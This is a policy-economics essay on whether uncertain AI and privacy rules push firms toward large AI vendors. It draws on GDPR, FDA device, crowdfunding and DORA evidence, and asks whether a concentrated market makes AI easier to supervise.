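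The GDPR raised the cost of data by 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14 percent for the largest fifth. For a software firm, the same calculation gives a rise in production costs of about 0.6 percent if the firm is small and 0.3 percent if it is large, a difference that would hardly decide who wins a market.

But the calculation covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. It leaves out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, and it leaves out uncertainty about the law, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. These two burdens are the most likely to fall harder on small firms. Surveys that they cite put the total cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for the largest. The largest firms can be thousands of times larger than a small business, so on those figures the small business pays far more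 relative to its sales. No official statistics exist to check the surveys, and a cost of $1.7 million would bankrupt many small firms if it were typical.

Small firms also had some reason to fear regulators. Of 1,730 publicly reported GDPR fines that Demirer and colleagues collected, a quarter were under €2,000, and many of those were against small businesses. The legal maximum was €20 million, so a firm that based its decisions on the maximum would have been far more cautious than one that knew the usual fine.

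### Did firms move from their own servers to the cloud?

The same records offer some evidence on whether privacy law makes firms rely more on large vendors. After the GDPR took effect, European customers were less likely than American ones to leave the cloud. Start-ups, which seldom own servers, cut their storage about as much as other firms, and so did firms that used no other cloud provider. So firms don't seem to have moved the data to their own machines or to another cloud provider.

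That fits only loosely with the idea that legal burdens tie customers to large suppliers. The sample contains only firms that were already steady customers before the law took effect, so it can't show whether the GDPR brought new customers to the cloud. The customers that stayed also bought less than they otherwise would have.

Renting servers also differs from buying AI, since the recruitment company could build its own summariser on them. The GDPR makes it more expensive for the company to keep old CVs for that purpose, but 100,000 CVs, even as PDFs, take up perhaps 10 gigabytes, which costs well under a euro a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. An extra 29 percent on that wouldn't affect any decision.

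The compliance work that Demirer and colleagues leave out might affect whether a company builds or buys. A company building its own CV summariser would have to establish that the law allows it to train a model on the CVs of people who applied years ago, and find a way to respond when one of them asks for deletion. A company that licenses a finished summariser avoids the training question, but it still holds its applicants' CVs and has to protect them, so most of its other GDPR duties are the same. The GDPR can therefore push a company towards a vendor only through the extra compliance work that building requires, and no study has measured that extra work.

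### Studies that found little harm, or some gain

Johnson (2023) writes in a review of the field, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, that economists have "largely—though not universally" documented harm to firms. He also led the website study that found the short rise in concentration. He lists reasons for caution: good control groups are hard to find, firms vary in how far they comply, and the law reduces the data that researchers can observe. For example, when visitors refuse tracking, a website will seem to have lost them even if they all still visit.

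Some studies found no damage. Zhuo and co-authors (2021), cited by Demirer and colleagues, found no short-term effect on the agreements that connect networks to form the internet. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied an online travel company that could no longer track some of its visitors. Frey and Presidente report that its revenue didn't change significantly, partly because advertisers valued the visitors it could still track more highly. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022) found that a large telecoms company targeted its offers better after it asked customers for consent. These gains went to established firms with many customers to ask, so they don't show that the law spared small firms.

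New firms also gained in some places, as did the makers of consent tools. Frey and Presidente also find that firms in industries that import a lot of European IT services filed more patents on privacy technology, such as systems for managing consent. They leave the effect on productivity to future research but expect it to be negative overall, partly because new compliance processes might only add costs.

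None of these studies measures the benefit that the law was meant to provide. If an app that made its money by selling its users' contact lists disappeared, Janßen and colleagues would count only the loss of the app in their estimate of lost benefit. Their data do show some improvement in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50 percent before the GDPR to about 44 percent afterwards, though only about two percentage points of that fall remain after they allow for an earlier trend. These benefits have no bearing on whether a market became more concentrated. But a government might accept some concentration in exchange for better privacy, and it would need more than these figures to judge whether that exchange is worthwhile.

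### Timing, and the first years of the AI Act

No one seems to have published a similar estimate of the AI Act's effect on investment in start-ups. The GDPR suggests when an effect might appear. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it two years later. The published study by Jia and co-authors found considerably smaller effects on venture deals between those dates than afterwards, and Demirer and colleagues found little change in firms' data before the deadline. But the profits of exposed technology firms were already lower in 2017, and fewer new apps were appearing before enforcement began.

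If investors treat the AI Act as they treated the GDPR, most of the effect will come around December 2027, when the duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses begin. A study of deals from 2025 or 2026 that found no effect would be weak evidence that the Act has none. A comparison with the United States would also be less reliable than it was in 2018, because a few very large funding rounds for American AI laboratories could make Europe appear to fall behind even if the Act had no effect. Researchers could instead compare start-ups within Europe, such as makers of hiring software and makers of marketing software. Both groups would face the same investors and economy, but only the makers of hiring software would have to worry about the high-risk rules.

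## Is it the doubt or the cost of complying that favours large firms?

The GDPR studies can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of compliance costs, because the law brought both on the same day. The doubt was also mostly about exactly what the GDPR required and how strictly regulators would enforce it. Most firms knew the law covered them, since almost any firm with customers or staff in Europe holds personal data. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a firm often has to work out first whether the heavy duties apply to it at all.

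Some websites did face something like scope uncertainty, but the deep cuts in vendors by sites with few EU visitors could reflect either that doubt or the size of the possible fine. Websites were also unsure how far they were responsible for their vendors. On 5 June 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whoever runs a page on Facebook shares responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data. The ruling settled part of the question as websites had feared, yet they added vendors back over the next six months. This is only a hint that enforcement mattered more than clarity, because the ruling concerned Facebook pages, not code on other sites.

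A website that might share the blame for a vendor's breach had a reason to prefer vendors it trusted, and a company choosing an AI hiring tool has the same reason. Much of the cost of complying with both laws is also fixed, which favours firms that can spread it over more sales.

The comparison with the GDPR is weaker in other respects. The average website had more than 14 vendors and lost little by dropping its least useful advertising network, whereas a recruitment company that drops its only screening tool goes back to reading CVs. Advertising networks pass each visitor's data among many firms, so every extra partner adds legal risk, while the vendor of a hiring tool can keep applicants' data to itself. The GDPR also pushes firms to hold less data, but the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep more, in logs and technical files.

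### Splitting the effect in two

In the earlier build-or-buy example, full compliance added €80,000 to the €100,000 cost of building a CV tool, but only €10,000 to the €130,000 cost of buying one. At a 50 percent chance of coverage, every firm bought. Only half would have bought if the law had been clear, so the cost of complying explains half of the purchases and doubt explains the other half. Doubt explains a larger share when coverage is less likely, as long as the chance is still high enough to make every firm buy.

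Cutting the cost of compliance would be a stronger remedy than clear guidance. With clear guidance, uncovered firms would go back to building, but covered firms would still buy from the vendor. If the government cut the builder's compliance cost from €80,000 to below €40,000, building with full compliance would cost less than the €140,000 price of buying, and no firm would buy, however unsure it was. Doubt therefore pushes firms towards vendors only when building with full compliance costs more than buying, and that cost gap can push them there even when the rules are clear.

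### When a regulator published guidelines

The closest thing to a study of doubt on its own comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest devices before anyone can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the pioneer, the first firm to win approval for a new kind of device, with the first firm to follow it. Both face the same law and agency, but the pioneer applies before anyone knows what evidence the agency will want.

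In medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007, pioneers spent 34 percent longer in the process than followers, or 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Research on drugs had instead found an advantage for pioneers. Drugs resemble one another more than devices do, and the FDA has had decades to settle its requirements for them.

Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with slow approvals. She also studied nine devices to see what changed after the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge the results. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval for later entrants then took about 40 percent less time, a drop of 6.1 months, from roughly 15 months to 9.

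Nine devices is a small sample, and the FDA chose which ones to write guidance for. The FDA may have written the guidance once its reviewers understood a device well, in which case approvals would have sped up anyway. Guidance can also lower costs, because a firm that knows which trial to run is less likely to start with the wrong one. Still, the guidance didn't change the legal test for approval, so this is decent evidence that doubt about procedure can be expensive.

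It also seems to affect which firms go first. In the 2014 conference version of the paper, Stern reported that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. If 40 percent of followers were constrained, for example, 19 to 30 percent of pioneers would be. In the published abstract, Stern writes more cautiously that small firms are less likely to be pioneers, which is "consistent with" higher costs for firms that find it hard to raise money. The abstract puts the cost of the delay at upwards of 7 percent of the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market, which a large company can bear more easily.

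The main weakness of Stern's study as evidence for the concentration argument is that every firm in it knew that the FDA's rules covered its device. The small firms also weren't shut out of the market. They entered more often as followers, after another firm had found out what the FDA wanted. A large vendor of hiring software might likewise go first, and small ones follow once it is clear what a good compliance file looks like. The large vendor's lead would then be temporary, unless its customers found it hard to switch by that point. The maker of a hiring tool also assesses its own system under the AI Act, so it risks an investigation after the sale rather than a wait for approval.

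### When a regulator made compliance cheaper

The FDA has also changed how much a device maker must do. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to measure the effect of compliance costs. Makers of top-class devices must run clinical trials, which cost an average of $75 million per device. In the middle class, a maker must show that its device is similar to one already on sale, which costs an average of $24 million and takes ten months. In the lowest class, a maker registers its factory and pays a small fee. Both averages come from a survey of device makers, who have an interest in reporting high costs.

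| Change after the move | From top to middle class | From middle to lowest class |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Tripled | Up 40% |
| Firms with no approved device before | Ten times as many entered | Three times as many entered |
| Established firms new to this type of device | Four times as many entered | No change |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No measurable change | Down 25% |

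Rogers compares each reclassified device type with similar types that were not reclassified, and finds that their trends did not differ before the change. Device makers called the timing unpredictable (the FDA took about ten years to reclassify one kind of contact lens), so few could have planned around it. Smaller firms and firms with little FDA experience increased their innovation most.

This is stronger evidence than any we have that doubt favours large firms, because Rogers measured entry directly and used control groups. It shows that lower compliance costs can bring many new firms into a market. It doesn't show that doubt is harmless, because a firm new to the FDA lacks the money for a trial and doesn't know what reviewers expect, and the lighter class spares it both problems. The changes also involved far more money than the AI Act is likely to require for a hiring tool, so we can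 infer little about Europe from the size of the effect.

### When a new industry got its first rules

Crowdfunding websites, which let many people lend to a business or invest in it, faced uncertainty more like that in the AI Act. Before a country wrote rules for them, it was often unclear whether banking or securities laws applied. *Sometimes, Always, Never*, published in *Management Science*, follows more than 1,603 platforms in 202 countries and territories from 2015 to 2020. It compares how lending changed in countries that had rules throughout, countries that introduced their first rules during the period, and countries that never had any.

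After a country introduced explicit rules, the number of its lending platforms rose by roughly a fifth relative to countries without rules. The average platform raised no more money than before, and market shares among platforms didn't change. The increase in platforms was larger where starting a business was expensive, where governments were unstable, and where established firms were more likely to sue newcomers. In countries that already had rules, adding more was associated with a drop of more than a third in the number of domestic platforms.

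Those results fit a simple account, in which the first clear rules let new firms in and further requirements push them out. They also cast doubt on the last step of the concentration argument, because clarity brought more competitors but the researchers found no change in how the market was divided.

The weak point is the measure of clarity, which counts how many of 16 subjects, such as licensing and disclosure, a country's rules cover. A country with more rules therefore scores as clearer. The researchers tried to separate clarity from strictness by having the language model GPT-3.5 grade how strict each text was, which is inventive but rough. The finding about additional rules rests on only eight countries or territories, and the rules had little effect on platforms that sell shares.

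Even a well-drafted law can leave firms in doubt if the regulator's abilities are limited. In *Regulatory Uncertainty and FinTech Innovation*, Campello, Cong and Dietrich (2025) model firms that must decide whether to develop a new financial technology before anyone knows whether it will do harm. The regulator studies the technology on a limited budget and can then only ban or allow it. If the regulator is bad at judging new technology, the only stable outcome is that it bans everything and firms stop trying to innovate. A more skilled and better-funded regulator is more predictable, and firms innovate more. When several firms compete for an overstretched regulator's attention, each innovates less than a single firm would if it had the regulator's full attention. The model is theoretical and was built for finance, though Campello, Cong and Dietrich say it extends to generative AI. By its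 logic, cutting a regulator's staff to help business could instead increase the doubt that holds new firms back.

### When doubt helps small firms

The interviews on digital health products in *Stuck in translation* suggest that unclear rules can instead favour small firms. Some participants thought that pharmaceutical companies were holding back because the rules were unclear, which left more of the field to start-ups. Others said that many developers, especially those who knew little about health regulation, launched without contacting a regulator first. A large company risks its reputation and money if a regulator acts against it, so a start-up with neither to lose may be more willing to treat an unclear rule as permission.

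*Navigating Medical Device Certification* draws on 22 interviews about the EU's medical device rules. One investor said unclear rules could be useful because "you can build your own story that it's a class I device", the class with the lightest duties. But many of the small firms interviewed discovered too late that their product was a medical device at all, so the unclear rules helped them only until someone asked about the product's status.

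These are a few people's opinions, and health is a heavily regulated field where large firms are unusually careful. Still, they show why we can't assume that doubt favours large firms. A large firm can afford lawyers to resolve the doubt, but a small one has less to lose by ignoring it. In the worked example, ignoring it was the cheapest option whenever the odds of coverage or the expected penalty were low.

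### Precise rules and open standards

Lawmakers can choose how much of this doubt to create. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard's content is decided afterwards, as when a court judges whether somebody drove at a "reasonable" speed. On this definition, the AI Act's exception for tools that don't "materially" influence a decision is a standard, and the Commission is turning parts of it into rules by publishing examples.

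Whether it is cheaper for the Commission to settle a question or leave it to firms depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose the Commission would spend €2 million to settle whether candidate summaries are high-risk, and each firm would otherwise pay a lawyer €2,000 to work it out. If 5,000 firms want such a tool, leaving the question open costs them €10 million in total, so a rule is cheaper. If only 100 firms want one, they spend €200,000, and leaving it open is cheaper. The lawyer also charges a 60-person company about as much as a bank, so leaving common questions open burdens small firms most.

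Kaplow separates how precise a rule is from when it is set, since a regulator can announce either a crude or a detailed rule in advance. Crude rules are easy to follow but cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A rule that "every tool that processes a CV is high-risk" would end the recruitment company's doubts, but it would also put a filing system under the heaviest duties. Detailed rules lead to fewer such errors but take longer to write and read, and if they are detailed enough, a small firm needs the lawyer again.

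*Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* (2019) argues that regulators want clear rules, honest markets and innovation, but have long managed at most two of the three. Clear rules tend either to protect the public through broad prohibitions or to leave room for new products and let some bad ones through.

### What each kind of line does

Governments have used six main measures to lighten AI rules for some firms or make the rules easier to follow. The measures differ in whether they remove doubt or compliance costs, and firms can game each one in a different way.

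| Device | Doubt about coverage | Compliance cost | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-power threshold | Removes nearly all of it | Removes it below the line | Training just under the line |
| Revenue threshold | Removes nearly all of it | Removes or reduces it below the line | Powerful models from companies with little revenue |
| Lighter duties for smaller firms | Leaves it | Reduces it | Ignoring rules that carry small fines |
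| Open-source exemption | Adds some, about what counts as open | Reduces it for the model's developer | Releasing a model that few can really use |
| Official technical standards | Leaves it, but settles how to comply | Reduces it | Lobbying over the text |
| Postponement | Leaves it, unless guidance comes first | Delays it | Rushing products out before the date |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law classes those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright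 Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report the results of their risk assessments.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that New York's RAISE Act was also aimed only at large developers of frontier models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the size threshold at $100 million spent on computing power for training. The governor's later amendments replaced this with a revenue threshold, as in California.

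The recruitment company can be sure that neither state's law covers it. Adapting an open-weight model to its own CVs would take nearly eight million times less computing than California's threshold. The vague parts of SB 53 affect only companies that already know the law covers them. Those companies have to assess any "foreseeable and material risk", in the statute's words, that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025)). What counts as foreseeable and material is debatable, but these companies have large legal departments to deal with the question. By contrast, the AI Act's rules for hiring tools list the duties in fairly detailed terms but are vague about who has to perform them.

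The EU bases its relief on firm size. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow simpler technical documentation and let a firm scale its quality management to its size, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. They also extend relief meant for firms with fewer than 250 staff to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. A firm must still work out whether its tool is high-risk before it can use the simpler forms. But on the arithmetic above, if the relief halved the builder's cost from €80,000 to €40,000, building would be as cheap as buying for every firm that complies.

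Lower fines for small firms reduce the pressure to buy from large vendors, but they also remove much of the pressure to obey the law. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. If the recruitment company has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the expected fine is €30,000, less than the extra €40,000 that it costs to buy a tool and comply. A company that thinks only about the fine will build its own tool and ignore the rule, even if it is certain that the rule applies.

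The open-source exemption doesn't cover an open-source tool that ranks applicants, because high-risk systems don't qualify. It mainly helps developers of general-purpose models, who can skip part of the documentation they would otherwise give to firms building on those models. When the Act was new, it was unclear exactly which licences counted as open. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 clarified much of this, for example by excluding licences that forbid commercial use.

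Official standards most help firms that know the AI Act covers them. The Act presumes that a provider following such a standard complies, so the provider does not have to guess what a regulator will accept. These standards are the closest thing in the Act to the guidance in Stern's study. However, large companies can more easily spare staff for the committees that write the standards, and a standard based on how a large company already works would be expensive for other firms to follow.

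The value of a postponement depends mostly on what happens during it. If a builder has to pay €80,000 sixteen months later than planned, the delay saves it only about €10,000 at 10 percent interest. Guidance that arrives before the new date can save it the full €80,000. Changing the law also creates work for firms that had prepared, since they must read it again. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, published in July 2026, Stan (2026) described Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. A common view was that the EU's simplification drive was too slow, too costly and too complicated. No study seems to have measured whether the delay to the AI Act changed what firms build or buy.

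### Staying inside the letter of the law

Any legal boundary gives some firms a reason to stay just within it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways a firm could save money by following the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that put the cost of compliance as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17 percent on top of development costs. Fines for the worst breaches reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, so a firm has good reason to avoid breaking the rules openly.

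They sort the strategies by whether the firm is trying to escape the whole Act, the duties from which the Act exempts some systems, or the category with the heaviest burden. Several look less promising now that the Commission has published its draft guidelines, which came out after the paper.

| Strategy | How it would work | Does it still look possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a human | A recruiter approves the AI's advice, so the firm argues that the system isn't autonomous | Hardly, since a human reviewer doesn't take a listed use off the list |
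| Add ordinary software | AI labels the CVs in advance and a plain keyword search retrieves them | Less than before, since the Commission looks at the joint output |
| Call the tool general-purpose | A product for schools is sold as an assistant for everyone | Only if the vendor consistently rules out high-risk uses |
| Narrow the stated purpose | Customers who go further take on the provider's duties | Yes, and the guidelines on when this happens are still to come |
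| Instruct instead of retrain | The customer changes the tool's behaviour with written prompts, and argues that it hasn't modified the system | Probably |
| Distil a smaller model | A developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs and stays under the computing threshold | Yes |

The strategies that survive tend to suit vendors. Yew and colleagues compare narrowing a stated purpose to a GDPR dispute in which Microsoft argued that a school, not Microsoft, was responsible for telling pupils what happened to their data. A customer that sticks to written instructions for fear of becoming a provider also remains dependent on a model it can't change.

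Avoiding a rule can also help firms that build their own tools. In the worked example, a covered firm pays €180,000 to build and comply or €140,000 to buy. If it could redesign its tool to fall outside the rule for less than €40,000, building would again be the cheapest option. Such avoidance isn't always cheating. Restricting candidate summaries to plain facts, for example, costs little and arguably serves the Act's purpose.

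So far these are mostly things that firms could do. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act and relied on older cases from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals, which gave them similar plants outside the legal definition. Precise definitions like that one are the easiest to plan around, because a firm facing a vague definition has to stay further from the boundary to be safe. Stern's results and the crowdfunding data suggest that a clear rule lets in more small competitors, but some of them will have entered with products that fall just outside the rule.

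### Dangerous models below the line

A more serious objection to thresholds based on computing power is that a small model can be dangerous. A developer can distil one from a much larger model, or strip out a model's safeguards with very little computing. Training also becomes more efficient over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 could be matched with 10²⁵ by spring 2028, and a developer that never exceeded California's threshold would have no duties under SB 53. New York's legislature addressed part of this problem in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which also counted models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

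Computing power is the wrong measure for the harms that the EU's list of high-risk uses is meant to prevent. A 7-billion-parameter model that ranks job applicants can discriminate as badly as the largest model. To cover such tools, a law has to define its scope by what they do, and descriptions of what software does are vaguer than numbers. Any law that covers these tools will therefore leave some employers and small software companies unsure whether it applies to them.

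Relying on lawsuits instead to keep small firms careful may not work well. Rogers found that dropping the FDA clearance requirement for low-risk devices reduced injuries and other adverse events, apparently because manufacturers lost the legal protection that came with clearance and feared lawsuits. But safety improved most at larger firms. A small firm can escape a ruinous judgment by going bankrupt, so the threat of one deters it less.

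For the most capable models, a regulator can keep a compute threshold and add a power to regulate models below it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. That brings back some doubt, but only for developers whose models are good enough to attract the Commission's attention. A company that uses a model to summarise CVs can ignore it. This doubt therefore does much less to push ordinary firms towards large vendors than doubt about the word "materially", which any employer using a language model may have to interpret.

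## Does a concentrated market make AI easier to oversee?

If compliance costs and uncertainty about the rules lead firms to buy AI from a few large providers, regulators might welcome it, since a change at one provider can alter the software that thousands of firms use. How much this helps regulators depends on whether they want to change how a tool is built or how people use it.

If the recruitment company's summariser leaves out part-time jobs, the fault is in its design. A vendor with 1,000 customers could fix it for all of them with one update, whereas 1,000 companies with their own summarisers would each have to find and fix it. But if recruiters reject anyone whose summary is shorter than five lines, the fault is in how they use the tool, and a vendor can do little except warn them. Concentration therefore gives a regulator more influence over design but little more over use, because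 there are as many recruiters as before.

Regulators can sometimes limit misuse by influencing how vendors design their products, though. Many website owners changed the default design of their cookie banners, but a regulator could have pressed the largest vendors to make the button for rejecting tracking harder to remove.

### Fewer firms to inspect

A regulator that can do 50 thorough inspections a year would need a century to inspect 5,000 companies that each run their own tool, but it could inspect five vendors ten times a year each. A large vendor also has staff who can answer technical questions and assets from which a fine can be collected, and it can't close down and reopen under another name. The recruitment company in the earlier example faced a maximum fine of €300,000 under the AI Act, while a vendor with a turnover of €10 billion could face €300 million for the same breach.

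The EU has partly centralised its AI supervision. The European Commission's AI Office already supervised the providers of general-purpose models. Under amendments that the Council of the EU adopted in 2026, it also has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide, but not hiring tools. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

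The recruitment company's choice of tool therefore also decides who supervises it:

| How the company gets its summariser | Supervisor of the tool's provider | Supervisor of the model's provider | Supervisor of the company's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses one that a large laboratory built on its own model | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| Licenses a start-up's tool built on the laboratory's model | National authority | AI Office | National authority |
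| Builds its own on an open-weight model | National authority | AI Office | National authority |

If firms switch to the large laboratories' own products, the AI Office would take over oversight of those products from 27 sets of national authorities, which might interpret a word like "materially" differently. That could reduce uncertainty about what the rules cover, at least for those products. The AI Office would gain no authority over how recruiters behave.

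The AI Office can demand documents and fine companies that supply misleading ones. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU and copy records, and providers of high-risk systems under its supervision have to report serious incidents to it. But the leading American laboratories do much of their research outside the EU, where officials have no power to enter, so the office depends largely on what the companies send it about that work. It also cannot enforce high-risk duties on hiring tools until those duties take effect in December 2027.

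A national authority that suspects one of these providers has to ask the AI Office to investigate. The office must reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it won't. The office's capacity is uncertain because the amendments provide for "adequate resources" but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget.

### How the EU supervises the banks' suppliers

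Finance offers a more developed example. Banks and insurers rent much of their computing from the same few companies, and a supervisor that inspects only the banks can't see into the machines they depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. It works in four steps:

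1. The authorities designate a supplier as critical if its failure would affect many financial firms and they couldn't easily replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. One authority takes the lead. It can demand documents and carry out inspections, even outside the EU if the supplier agrees and the other country doesn't object.
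3. The lead authority makes recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't.
4. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

A supplier that withholds information can be made to pay up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it does so, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or nearly €500 million over six months. A supplier that rejects a recommendation faces no such penalty.

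That leaves the fourth step as the real threat, and concentration weakens it. If a bank could move to another cloud company in a month, a supervisor might well order it to leave. If the move would take three years and there were only two other companies, the order would hurt the bank more than the supplier, and the supplier would know that. DORA's list also included no specialist AI laboratory. When a bank uses a laboratory's model through its cloud account, supervisors directly oversee the cloud company but not the laboratory.

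### The demands on Anthropic and OpenAI

American regulators have reached much of the AI market by seeking information from a few companies. In January 2024 the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered five companies to explain their investments and cloud partnerships in generative AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) describes an inquiry that sought information from seven companies about chatbots used by children and teenagers.

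The FTC's most recent demands went to only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which it subpoenaed after a run of safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concern possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays from the original story. Together the two companies received about two thirds of business spending on models in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey. Two subpoenas could hardly have reached as much of the market if it had been split among fifty developers.

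So far the public record shows requests for evidence but no product changes. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to changes in how its models are designed, which would give the FTC leverage over design. But the FTC has no general AI safety rule to enforce. It has to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for example by advertising a safeguard that didn't work. A company that promised less would be harder to pursue. The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations, according to the source behind the original story, perhaps because it doesn't want to rely only on what the two companies choose to tell it.

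### When the regulator needs the company

Governments are also customers of AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The FTC is a separate agency, and there is no sign that those contracts affected its investigation. Still, an order to withdraw a widely used model would interrupt work elsewhere in the same government, and the disruption would be greater if few other models could replace it. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty with cloud companies.

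A regulator knows less than the company it supervises, and comparing several companies helps close the gap. If one vendor claims that testing a hiring tool for bias is technically impossible and three others publish their test results, the regulator has good reason to doubt the claim. A regulator that oversees only one vendor has to take the company's word or develop its own expertise.

Large companies also help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required outside evaluators of models to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent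 catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

AI developers know things that legislators need to hear, and a company that proposes rules for itself isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. But the court test in this bill would have favoured the company, because the company holds most of the evidence that its model is dangerous, and the government would have had to obtain that evidence to meet the test.

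Concentration also gives a company more reason to lobby. If a weaker rule would save an industry €100 million a year, a company with 40 percent of the market would gain about €40 million, enough to pay for a large team of lobbyists. If 1,000 equal firms shared the saving, each would gain €100,000 and most would leave the lobbying to someone else. Small firms do organise, for example through the app developers' association ACT, but ACT got much of its funding from Apple.

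### One authority for the largest platforms

The GDPR is a precedent for having one authority handle the largest companies. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority in the country where it has its main European base. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland, a country of about five million people whose tax revenue depends heavily on a few American companies.

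On 25 May 2018, the day enforcement began, the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook was forcing its users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish authority was prepared to accept Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, largely for poor explanations to users. Other countries' authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled the Irish. The final decision came in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint. It fined Facebook €210 million and required Meta to find a different legal basis for its advertising.

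Ireland has since imposed larger fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, though the board had to instruct it to impose that one. France had already fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020 under separate rules on cookies, which let each country act for itself.

The Facebook case supports both sides. One decision forced a change that affected every Facebook user in the EU, which no number of cases against small websites could have done. But concentrating supervision in one place made it slow, and it reached the right result, as the board read the law, only because other authorities could intervene. Meta disputed that reading. The AI Office avoids part of the Irish problem because it belongs to the EU, so no single country's tax revenue is at stake. But national authorities have less power to correct it. They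 can ask it to act and are entitled to its reasons if it refuses, but the amendments don't let them outvote it.

Enforcing rules against many small firms has weaknesses too. Many GDPR fines on small businesses were probably too low to have much effect on other firms.

### Shared failures

A fault spreads through a concentrated market as quickly as a repair does. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

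Hiring tools can fail together in a less visible way. Suppose an applicant is qualified for jobs at five employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects one qualified person in ten. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same tool and it treats her CV the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Qualified applicants get the same number of wrong rejections on average either way, but with a shared tool the rejections all fall on the same people, who may never get an interview anywhere. No single employer would notice anything unusual, so a regulator would have to look for the fault, but could then fix it everywhere at once.

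Customers could do some of the oversight. A large bank can insist on test results and audit rights before it signs a contract. A 60-person company has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and its main protection is the ability to switch vendors, which weakens when there are fewer to choose from.

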